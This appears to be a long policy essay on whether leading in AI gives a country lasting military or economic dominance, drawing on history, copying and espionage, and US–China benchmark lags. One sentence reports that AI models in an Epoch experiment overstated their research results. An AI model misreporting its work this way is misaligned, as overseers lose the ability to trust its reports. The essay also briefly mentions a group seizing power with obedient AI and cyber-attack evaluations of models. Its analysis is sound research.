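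Armies may be able to buy AI cheaply if private companies have already paid to develop it. In a 2018 article that Ding and Dafoe quote, Horowitz wrote that commercially driven AI could therefore reach armed forces around the world quickly and narrow the gap between the United States and China. He also acknowledged that the most important military uses might come only from military research, or that only the richest countries might be able to afford the compute. Even if the software is cheap, reorganizing an army to use it may be expensive, and an excellent planning model doesn't help a general's staff if they ignore it.

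### What electricity did to armed forces

Ding and Dafoe doubt that general-purpose technologies make military power more even between countries. In their view, an army adopting electricity needs not only a dynamo but also electricians, spare parts and dozens of applications, most of which depend on civilian industry. They therefore expect a general-purpose technology to favor armed forces that can draw on a strong industrial base in that technology.

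Ding and Dafoe give Russia as an example. Its forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, when they jammed Japanese radio. But Russia's electrical industry was too weak for it to take full advantage of military electrification as Britain did, and its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe contrast electricity with the submarine, a much narrower technology. All the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913, thirteen years after the US Navy introduced the first modern submarine. A single type of autonomous weapon might spread as quickly as the submarine did, while the wider military use of AI might take as long as electrification.

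The US Navy was slow to use radio even though it had the support of a strong electrical industry. It could have started in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate radio fully into its operations. Ship captains and fleet commanders had been used to making their own decisions at sea, and senior officers saw that radio would let people on land give them orders. It took the First World War, acts of Congress and presidential orders to complete the change.

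Electricity also changed war by changing factories. Britain had 154 airplanes when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by its end, an increase that Ding and Dafoe attribute to cheap, plentiful electricity. The important early military uses of electricity were in communications, searchlights and the control of guns, although popular writers had predicted electric rays that would destroy armies. AI forecasts that focus on autonomous weapons could similarly miss the technology's main military effects.

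One well-chosen application of a technology can affect a war long before the technology has transformed the armed forces as a whole. Radar, one of electricity's most important military uses, did not arrive until the 1940s, but the British fleet received radio in 1900. By one assessment that Ding and Dafoe quote, radio intelligence was the most important single factor in defeating Germany's submarines in the First World War.

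Their theory doesn't necessarily favor China either. The relevant industrial base is in AI, where American companies are strong, although China's general manufacturing strength matters for producing drones. In a working paper summarized on his *Research* page, Ding finds that China lags significantly behind the United States in using technology, facilities and personnel for both military and civilian purposes, though many American analysts believe the opposite.

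### Rapid progress and slow institutions

Someone can accept very optimistic forecasts about AI and still hold a version of this view. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects on society more than how fast the models improve (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026).

Kapoor and his coauthors use a chart to sort people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a capability and its effects. They put many AI chief executives in a corner they call technological determinism, where superintelligence overcomes the obstacles. In the opposite corner are people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and his coauthors want to take both AI and the obstacles seriously,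 and to reform the institutions. If drug trials hold back new medicines, for instance, they ask how to make the trials faster.

Governments therefore have a larger role than a count of delays would suggest. If organizations determine how quickly AI is adopted, a country could gain more by changing how its hospitals, companies and armed forces work than by getting a slightly better model a few months sooner. Today's delays are also not a reliable forecast, because a government may remove some of them.

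Kapoor and colleagues also take automated AI research seriously, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is some evidence that AI won't soon reorganize a company or a navy by itself, since such work rarely has a checkable answer. The results apply only to the agents tested, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations as models improve.

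### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

Believers in a decisive AI lead can reasonably reply that people had to train electricians and redesign factories to use electricity, whereas AI can already do some of the equivalent work itself. It can write the software that connects it to a company's records, teach employees to use it and suggest better ways to organize their jobs. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who also reviewed Ding's book, ask whether AI might be unique because it replaces workers and so drives its own diffusion.

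The reply is most convincing about skills. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who championed electricity, complained that the men who became proficient in it kept leaving the Navy for civilian jobs. A sufficiently capable model could do the work of an expert engineer on every ship. This would weaken the link in Ding's theory between broad technical education and adoption, and favor the country with the best models and enough chips to run them. Ding's historical cases can't rule this out, because no earlier general-purpose technology could do the engineering that its own adoption required.

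The cases are more informative about delays that had little to do with a shortage of skill. Factories had to replace equipment, and AI can't do that by thinking faster, although capable robots might eventually help. The captains who resisted radio understood that it would weaken their authority. Commanders and managers may resist AI for the same reason, perhaps more strongly if it makes decisions that used to be theirs. War or competition can overcome such resistance, as it did in the Navy, but a better model might not.

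Scholars also have only a few industrial revolutions to learn from, and they already know how each one ended. Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, objects that Ding's theory works mainly in hindsight, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can look for early signs, such as how many fields have patents that mention a technology. Wei and Solingen similarly object that Ding doesn't specify in advance which training institutions will work, so researchers may infer that institutions are good because adoption succeeded, then use those institutions to explain the success.

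Ding's cases also concern economic growth over decades, while the claim about dominance includes much faster military effects. Ding (2023) told the Senate intelligence committee that his testimony had "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security. For example, a cyberweapon that a small unit can use immediately doesn't require millions of businesses to adopt AI.

Faster adoption would also make the lag in models more important. In the earlier example, the follower took 20 percent less time than the leader and saved two years out of ten. If AI cut the leader's adoption time to two years, the follower would save only about five months, which wouldn't quite make up for a six-month lag. With a 20 percent advantage and a six-month lag, the follower can overtake only if the leader needs more than two and a half years. Software companies may soon adopt new AI faster than that, but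 a navy that took fifteen years to accept radio probably won't.

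## The view that rivals would copy the lead away

Rivals can usually copy the AI leader's new ideas faster than the leader can discover them. If ideas leak fast enough, the leader never gets far enough ahead to make most of the world's discoveries or overpower anyone.

### A short lead in a fast-moving world

People who expect leaks often compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, when technology advanced in several countries at once and no single power left all the others behind. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the forecast AI 2027, assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project would become able to take over the world.

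His argument began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were soon obsolete themselves. By his rough estimate, the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. A 30-year lead would therefore have been decisive at several points in the last three centuries. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage, and leads of about a year are fairly normal in technology.

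Kokotajlo also argued that rivals wouldn't erase the lead by copying. In his simple model, each project can publish an idea or hoard it, and can use its own hoarded ideas along with all public ones. The project with the largest hoard makes the fastest progress, so its hoard grows, even if the rest of the world together produces far more ideas. He expected spies and leakers to work at roughly their present speed, because they would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but it was trying to guard an entire economy for decades, while an AI company might only have to guard itself for a year or so.

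The company would also have to resist selling what it had. Kokotajlo thought investors could fund it in the meantime, as Google's parent company was then funding DeepMind. That assumption looks weaker now that the leading developers compete to sell their models.

### Ideas and calendar time

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a serious mistake in his own argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compared two projects to cars that join a highway three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars, the distance between them still grows, but the gap in seconds shrinks.

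Suppose the leader has 100 ideas and the follower has 80, and both double their stock every year. The follower lags by about 3.9 months, the time it needs to reach 100 ideas. Now suppose that shared progress, such as published research, makes both ten times faster. The leader still has 25 percent more ideas, and the gap in ideas grows faster than before, but the lag falls to about 12 days.

Kokotajlo's original argument depended on the lag lasting for months or years while progress accelerated. He concluded that if most progress is shared, keeping a three-year lead through such a period is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War has the same problem, because it works only if the lead, measured in calendar time, lasts through the acceleration.

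If only the leader speeds up tenfold, then after six months it has 3,200 ideas and the follower has about 113. Even if the follower then gets the same speedup, it remains almost six months behind, when six months brings as much progress as five years did before. The table shows that the size of the gap depends heavily on the length of the delay.

| Time before the follower also speeds up | Leader's ideas as a multiple of the follower's | Lag once both are fast |
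|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 12 days |
| 1 month | 2.1 | 39 days |
| 3 months | 5.9 | 3.1 months |
| 6 months | 28 | 5.8 months |

Whether the lead lasts depends largely on whether the speedup is private, and for how long. Automated AI research inside one company could be private at first, but rivals would share most of any speedup that comes from papers, commercial models and widely available chips.

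It is less clear which kind of lead matters in a war. Armies fight with the technology they have, so the gap in ideas may matter more than how soon the enemy would catch up. But if a 25 percent advantage wasn't decisive before, it is hard to see why speeding up both sides would make it so, especially as a 12-day lag leaves little time to build anything with the extra ideas. Kokotajlo admitted that his model didn't settle this. He still thought that a single company doing about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research when the acceleration began would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

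### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain dominance without fighting, if its economy became much larger than everyone else's combined. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson investigates whether a lead in AI could do this. His starting point is that once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, an economy can use its output to make more workers, who then produce more output. Growth would get faster as the economy got bigger. Davidson represents this with the equation

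Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's initial output, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, which makes this the *p* = 2 case of the earlier equation for AI research.

In a hypothetical example, two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, and each grows at a rate proportional to its output. At first, the larger grows by 3 percent a year and the smaller by 2 percent. After 30 years their outputs are 600 and 100, and three years later they are 6,000 and about 118. A few months after that, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so the equation can describe only a limited period. Davidson also notes that most economists don't expect human-level AI to accelerate growth much.

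Trade makes the leader's task harder. Countries that trade grow somewhat like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so in this model the rest of the world could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with its trading partners. Davidson thinks either the United States or China might reach that share by leading in AI. He notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

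Even a country with more than half of world output would depend on others for some essential goods, such as advanced chips, which no country can make entirely by itself. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that expected its economy to double every year or faster might accept that loss, or it might reduce trade gradually and avoid most of the damage.

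Davidson finds copying a much stronger objection. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century partly because they could adopt technologies that already existed. AI companies also reveal a lot when they sell or advertise their work. He thinks OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved with extra computing. A buyer can also take apart a chip or a robot to learn how it was made. To prevent copying, the leading country's government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies.

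The leader would also have strong reasons to build its new machines abroad. Superintelligent AI could supply designs and instructions, but building the machines would still require factories, raw materials and, at first, human workers, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI might direct workers in a German factory as they built advanced robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany. If several American companies were competing to sell AI, the German manufacturer might keep most of the profit. The US government could ban the sales, but then German companies might buy Chinese AI instead.

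Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to block copying. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls. A small group that had seized power and used obedient AI to run the government might also manage it. He says he is unsure how much technology would spread after such advances in AI.

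The same reasoning applies to a bloc led by China. China might have an easier time in one respect, because it already has so much of the world's manufacturing that it would need fewer foreign factories. But it would still have to keep its companies from selling the machines.

### Whether copying would speed up too

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson for much the same reason he had given in 2019. He expects people to copy technology at human speed even when AI invents it far faster.

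Suppose engineers normally need two years to take apart a new machine, understand it and produce their own. If the leader is advancing 100 times faster than normal, it makes 200 years of ordinary progress while they work. If the engineers' own AI makes copying ten times faster, they finish in about ten weeks, but by then the leader is 20 years of ordinary progress ahead of the machine they copied. If copying also becomes 100 times faster, they end up only two years of ordinary progress behind the leader, as they would today.

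Davidson saw no reason why AI would speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with useful clues. The disagreement depended on who has the AI. Davidson imagined capable AI on both sides, while Kokotajlo imagined that the leader had superintelligence and everyone else had much weaker systems or none. If followers can buy the leader's best model, or have one nearly as good, Davidson's position is more convincing. Otherwise Kokotajlo's is, at least for a while.

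Kokotajlo also thinks espionage would become harder, because a foreign government can't easily recruit a spy in a company whose research staff consists of AI systems. Davidson agrees, though he suspects that most technology spreads through sales and publications rather than spying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions other analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

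Kokotajlo accepts that the leader would build machines in other countries, but doubts that this would protect those countries, because European empires also built mines and railroads on land they had not previously owned. Davidson replies that foreign governments could tax the new factories, and companies with rare skills could bargain for a large share of the profits. His main example is ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines used to produce advanced chips. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent rival could work around ASML, perhaps by hiring its staff or buying from its suppliers.

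Whether followers can catch up also depends on how long the industrial buildup takes. If AI progress levels off and building robots and factories then takes many years, followers can get almost equally good AI while there is still time to use it. Kokotajlo concedes that they might then nearly catch up, but he expects the buildup to be much faster. Davidson is less confident about that.

### The durable-lead assumption

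In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticizes governments that weaken safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lead that rivals can't quickly erase. The evidence available at the time suggested that leads don't last that long. On one popular ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent to 1.7 percent in the thirteen months to February 2025, even though the United States had more compute.

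Abiri's explanation includes people moving between employers and countries. In 2022, 47 percent of top AI researchers had done their undergraduate studies in China. Confidentiality agreements may stop a researcher from taking a particular secret to a new job, but not general skills and a good sense of which methods work.

Falling costs are another part of the explanation, though they are weaker evidence than they appear. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. This made it much easier to match the best models of 2020, but the leading companies had better models by then, and they could use the cheaper methods too. Lower costs help a follower catch up only if the leader benefits less from them, perhaps because it is reaching limits that the follower has not.

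Abiri accepts that giving up safety rules for a temporary lead might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. The criticism is therefore strongest if AI progress is fairly ordinary. If Kokotajlo is right about a private hundredfold speedup, a lead could bring such benefits even if it disappeared within a year.

Other critics doubt that the United States and China are in a two-way race. Amadori and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who wrote in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a race between the two countries for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. He thinks the real race to human-level AI is mostly among American companies. He argues that many people who promote the story of a race with China benefit from the investment and permissive regulation it encourages.

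An article in Transformer by one of Chan's coauthors gives an early example. According to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided it was just a sales pitch. The article also supports Chan's view that Beijing is not aiming for human-level AI. China's AI Plus plan never mentions human-level AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute.

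If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China isn't trying to reach the frontier, the United States may stay ahead for longer. But American companies that are racing one another have good reasons to release and sell each advance quickly, which gives Chinese developers more to copy. Ó hÉigeartaigh also warns that talk of a race could be self-fulfilling. If China became convinced that it was in a race, it would presumably try much harder to catch up.

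### Weapons that are hard to copy

The history of military technology is more encouraging for the leader. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons are now too complex to reproduce just by stealing a design. Horowitz, by contrast, has warned that military technology could become more "lootable" as it relies more on commercial products.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli compare two attempts at imitation. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, which made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. Germany still produced comparable ships within three to five years, partly by using its civilian industry's skills in steel and chemicals. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, British and German guns were about equally accurate.

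China began work on a stealth fighter in the 1990s, aided by extensive cyber espionage and far more access to foreign technology than Germany had had. Twenty years later, the Gillis judged its aircraft still inferior to the American F-22. Mauro Gilli said in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019) that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in the previous decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. This comparison ends in 2018, so it shows that copying was slow but leaves open whether China would eventually catch up.

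Part of the difference is the number of things that can go wrong. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. A country therefore needs suitable laboratories, machine tools and experienced workers before it can use a stolen design. Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them.

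Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning people learn it through experience and can't fully write it down. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, and none of them could have explained the whole aircraft to a foreign government. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States tried to reproduce Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, it found few records and almost none of the original experts. It took ten years and more than $90 million to succeed.

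The argument applies much better to some technologies than to others. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) says the Gillis' argument is strong for very advanced weapons that draw on many parts of industry. Many useful drones are far simpler. In 2019 Mauro Gilli said the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded away, but the war in Ukraine revived it. A scientific discovery may be even easier to copy if a rival needs only a chemical formula or a proof. Leaks could therefore destroy the leader's advantage in science while leaving much of its advantage in submarines and fighters.

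This would help whichever country already had the relevant factories and experience, which might not be the leader in AI. Even with the best AI, China would face many of the practical difficulties of building a better jet engine. The United States might find China's experience in mass-producing batteries and motors just as hard to copy.

AI could weaken this protection. The Gillis thought in 2019 that machine learning could assist human creativity and intuition but not replace them. Models now design and run some research projects, so a future model might learn enough from tests and failures to do the work of an experienced weapons team. Its knowledge would be stored in its weights. The Gillis quote Ashton Carter, a former secretary of defense, and his coauthors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", but weights are a computer file. A rival that stole them could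 get the experience of thousands of engineers at once, though it would still need the machine tools.

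## How far the United States is ahead in AI, and whether the gap is growing

Most measurements put China several months behind the United States in AI, close to Sullivan's estimate of six months. Published figures range from about six weeks to 14 months, mainly because researchers test different models on different tasks. It is harder to tell whether the lead is growing, because the usual way of measuring a lag is slow to show changes.

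### Turning test scores into months

To measure a lag, researchers need a scale on which they can compare models that took different tests. The research group Epoch AI built one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the results of many benchmarks (standard tests). It borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory, which estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. The US government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a simple version in which the probability that a model solves a task is

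p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model that solves half of a hard set of tasks therefore gets a higher rating than one that solves half of an easy set.

The lag is the time since an American model first reached the score that a Chinese model has now. In April 2026, for example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. That put it between GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released that November, so it was between five and eight months behind. The score is also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, which extends from below GPT-5 to above GPT-5.5, two models released more than eight months apart.

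### What the tests have found

By Epoch's measure, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch's figures for 2026 compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds nearly the same lags from July 2024 on when it counts only Chinese open-weight models.

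CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, weighting the fields equally. It chose the tests before seeing the results. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher on CAISI's scale, which means it would solve more than 90 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving.

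The table adds later results, including two measurements of cyber ability alone, from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 about as capable as an OpenAI model from December 2025.

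| Models | Measurement | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | Epoch AI, general index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Best open-weight models | Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | May 2026 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | July 2026 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, cyber ability | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
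| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cyber ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightened restrictions on chips and distillation.

### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek's own results would put V4 level with American models that were two months old rather than eight. Both sets of results may be accurate, because some tests are too easy to separate the models. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. On a private software test that CAISI built, V4 scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

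Developers can also train on public test questions, either deliberately or because they fail to filter them out. *How far behind are open models?* measures how long open-weight models took to reach each score after a closed model first did. The lag is four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. But to keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a poorly configured host can lower a model's score. The true lag may therefore be somewhat shorter than the private figure, although the same analysis speculates that it is longer still on real work.

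The breadth of the tests had an especially large effect on the estimated gap for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 was only about a month and a half behind the US frontier on a popular index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of that index. On Epoch's broader index, a preliminary calculation put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

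Kimi K3 did much worse in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models. The two institutes stressed that they had run only a few tests and that the network had no active defenders.

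One possible reason for this uneven performance is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude, which blocks advanced requests for cyberattacks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. But Kimi K3 was not simply a weaker copy, since it led every American model on a test of web page design and shared the lead in writing fast code for AI chips.

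A small gap in scores can also coincide with a lag of many months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In CAISI's mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 also scored within 3 points of each other, but DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind overall.

Nearly all these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's employees could use Claude Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the true lag is longer than the measured one only if American companies wait longer to release theirs. The blogger thinks they do, because American companies are unsure how the law will treat models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

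### Months compared with three years

Amodei's example of Marines fighting swordsmen assumes a three-year lag. A seven-month lag is about a fifth of that, and the longest American lead over China that Epoch has found since 2023 is well under half.

The same seven-month lead would be a larger advantage if AI improved faster, but progress would have to be about five times as fast for seven months to equal three years at the old pace. The speed of AI research therefore matters as much as the length of the lag.

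### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The best evidence of a speedup comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR based the estimate largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, where scores were rising 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

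Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, it has useful methods that its rivals lack, and it would lose part of its lead if those methods leaked.

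METR found a smaller speedup, 1.4 times, when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic may also have sped up more than its competitors, in which case the acceleration reflects its own progress more than that of the United States as a whole.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and a Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek's R1, matched it on several tests a little over four months later. The gap between open-weight and closed models was then at its smallest.

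If AI is now causing the speedup, the advantage might last longer, because better models would help build the next ones. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company crosses a threshold for this when it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. A few days earlier, Anthropic had written in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had also found it plausible that Anthropic's models from July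 had crossed an early warning threshold.

Cotra calculated that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But METR could look for bottlenecks only at the speeds Anthropic had already reached. A shortage of chips for experiments, for example, might become serious only when AI produced ideas much faster than the company could test them.

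In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, Sol achieved only 15 percent of its gain and Fable 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they could have invented it.

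Epoch's test is consistent with METR's estimate, because an AI that writes code, runs experiments and fixes errors can make human researchers much faster even if it rarely has an important new idea. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws the same distinction between easily checked tasks and open-ended research. The Claude agents in Anthropic's supervision project also had a fixed goal and a score to improve. For the lead to reinforce itself as strongly as advocates expect, AI would have to come up with more of the important new ideas. That change may also become harder to detect, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

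### What a speedup would do to the lag

Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind when American progress doubles in speed. If they continue at the old pace, seven months later they will reach the level the Americans were at when the speedup began. The measured lag will still be seven months, because that is how long ago the Americans were at that level. But in those seven months the Americans will have made as much progress as used to take 14, so the gap in ability will have doubled.

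Whether the gap grows depends on whether China speeds up too. If better models cause the speedup, Chinese developers might get it seven months after the Americans did, when their own models become equally good.

| Time since the leader sped up | Lag if the follower never speeds up | Gap in ability | Lag if the follower speeds up after 7 months | Gap in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 7 months | 7 | 7 months | 7 |
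| 7 months | 7 months | 14 | 7 months | 14 |
| 12 months | 9.5 months | 19 | 7 months | 14 |
| 24 months | 15.5 months | 31 | 7 months | 14 |

The gap in ability is measured in months of progress at the old pace. If the leader's pace of progress doubles once and the follower gets the same speedup later, the leader's advantage becomes larger but then stays stable. The lag grows only if something holds the follower back, such as a shortage of chips, or if the leader keeps accelerating.

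METR compared progress since October 2025 with the earlier period. On these assumptions, the lag would not have begun to lengthen until about May 2026, so measurements from that spring can't show whether the gap is growing. Later measurements are hard to combine. UK AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026. Epoch later put it at 6–7 months, which might mean it was widening again, but Epoch used different tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the general lag has grown since January 2025.

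The trend also differs between American companies. By scaling01's estimates in July, Anthropic was pulling away from the Chinese developers, gaining 25 points a year on Epoch's index compared with about 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. OpenAI was gaining only about 14. Anthropic's rate falls to 18 without Mythos Preview, whose score scaling01 had to estimate. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. Some evidence suggests that the lead is growing, but it depends heavily on Anthropic's results and on the choice of index.

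### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, illustrates more concretely how much a lead of months can matter. UK AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen since it began testing in 2023.

OpenAI reached this level with GPT-5.5, which it released sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview was clearly better at developing ways to exploit known flaws, scoring 57 percent to GPT-5.5's 41 percent, but GPT-5.5 did slightly better on a set of security puzzles. Companies in the same country can evidently catch up with one another much faster than China catches up with the United States.

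Chinese developers were still well behind in the summer. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on the test where Mythos Preview had scored 57, and by then the best American models had reached 76. The scores come from separate rounds of testing, so the comparison is approximate. In October, Epoch found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That would be about March or April, close to when Mythos Preview arrived, but GLM-5.3 was not clearly equal to Mythos Preview. Epoch also reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users received the update.

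The United States therefore had at least three months, and probably six or more, in which no Chinese company had released a comparable model. UK AISI describes such a lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before others get similar tools without the same safeguards. A government could also use those months to break into a rival's systems. The two uses conflict when both countries run the same software, because publishing a fix also protects the rival, while keeping a flaw secret for an attack leaves the leader's own computers exposed.

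The advantage also fades as people fix the flaws. The leader can renew it with a better model, as American companies had done by July, but each new model gives only another limited head start unless the leader uses it to achieve something lasting. There is little public evidence of what, if anything, the United States gained over China during those months.

China may take longer to match Mythos Preview's general ability than the usual lag suggests. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score on Epoch's index in March 2027, 11 months after the model was announced, with a plausible range of about nine to 14 months. The trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, pointed to late December 2026. The projected wait is longer than the roughly five-month lag scaling01 gave for Kimi K3 because the usual measure of lag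 excludes models that nobody has matched yet.

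## Whether the best AI models make the most discoveries

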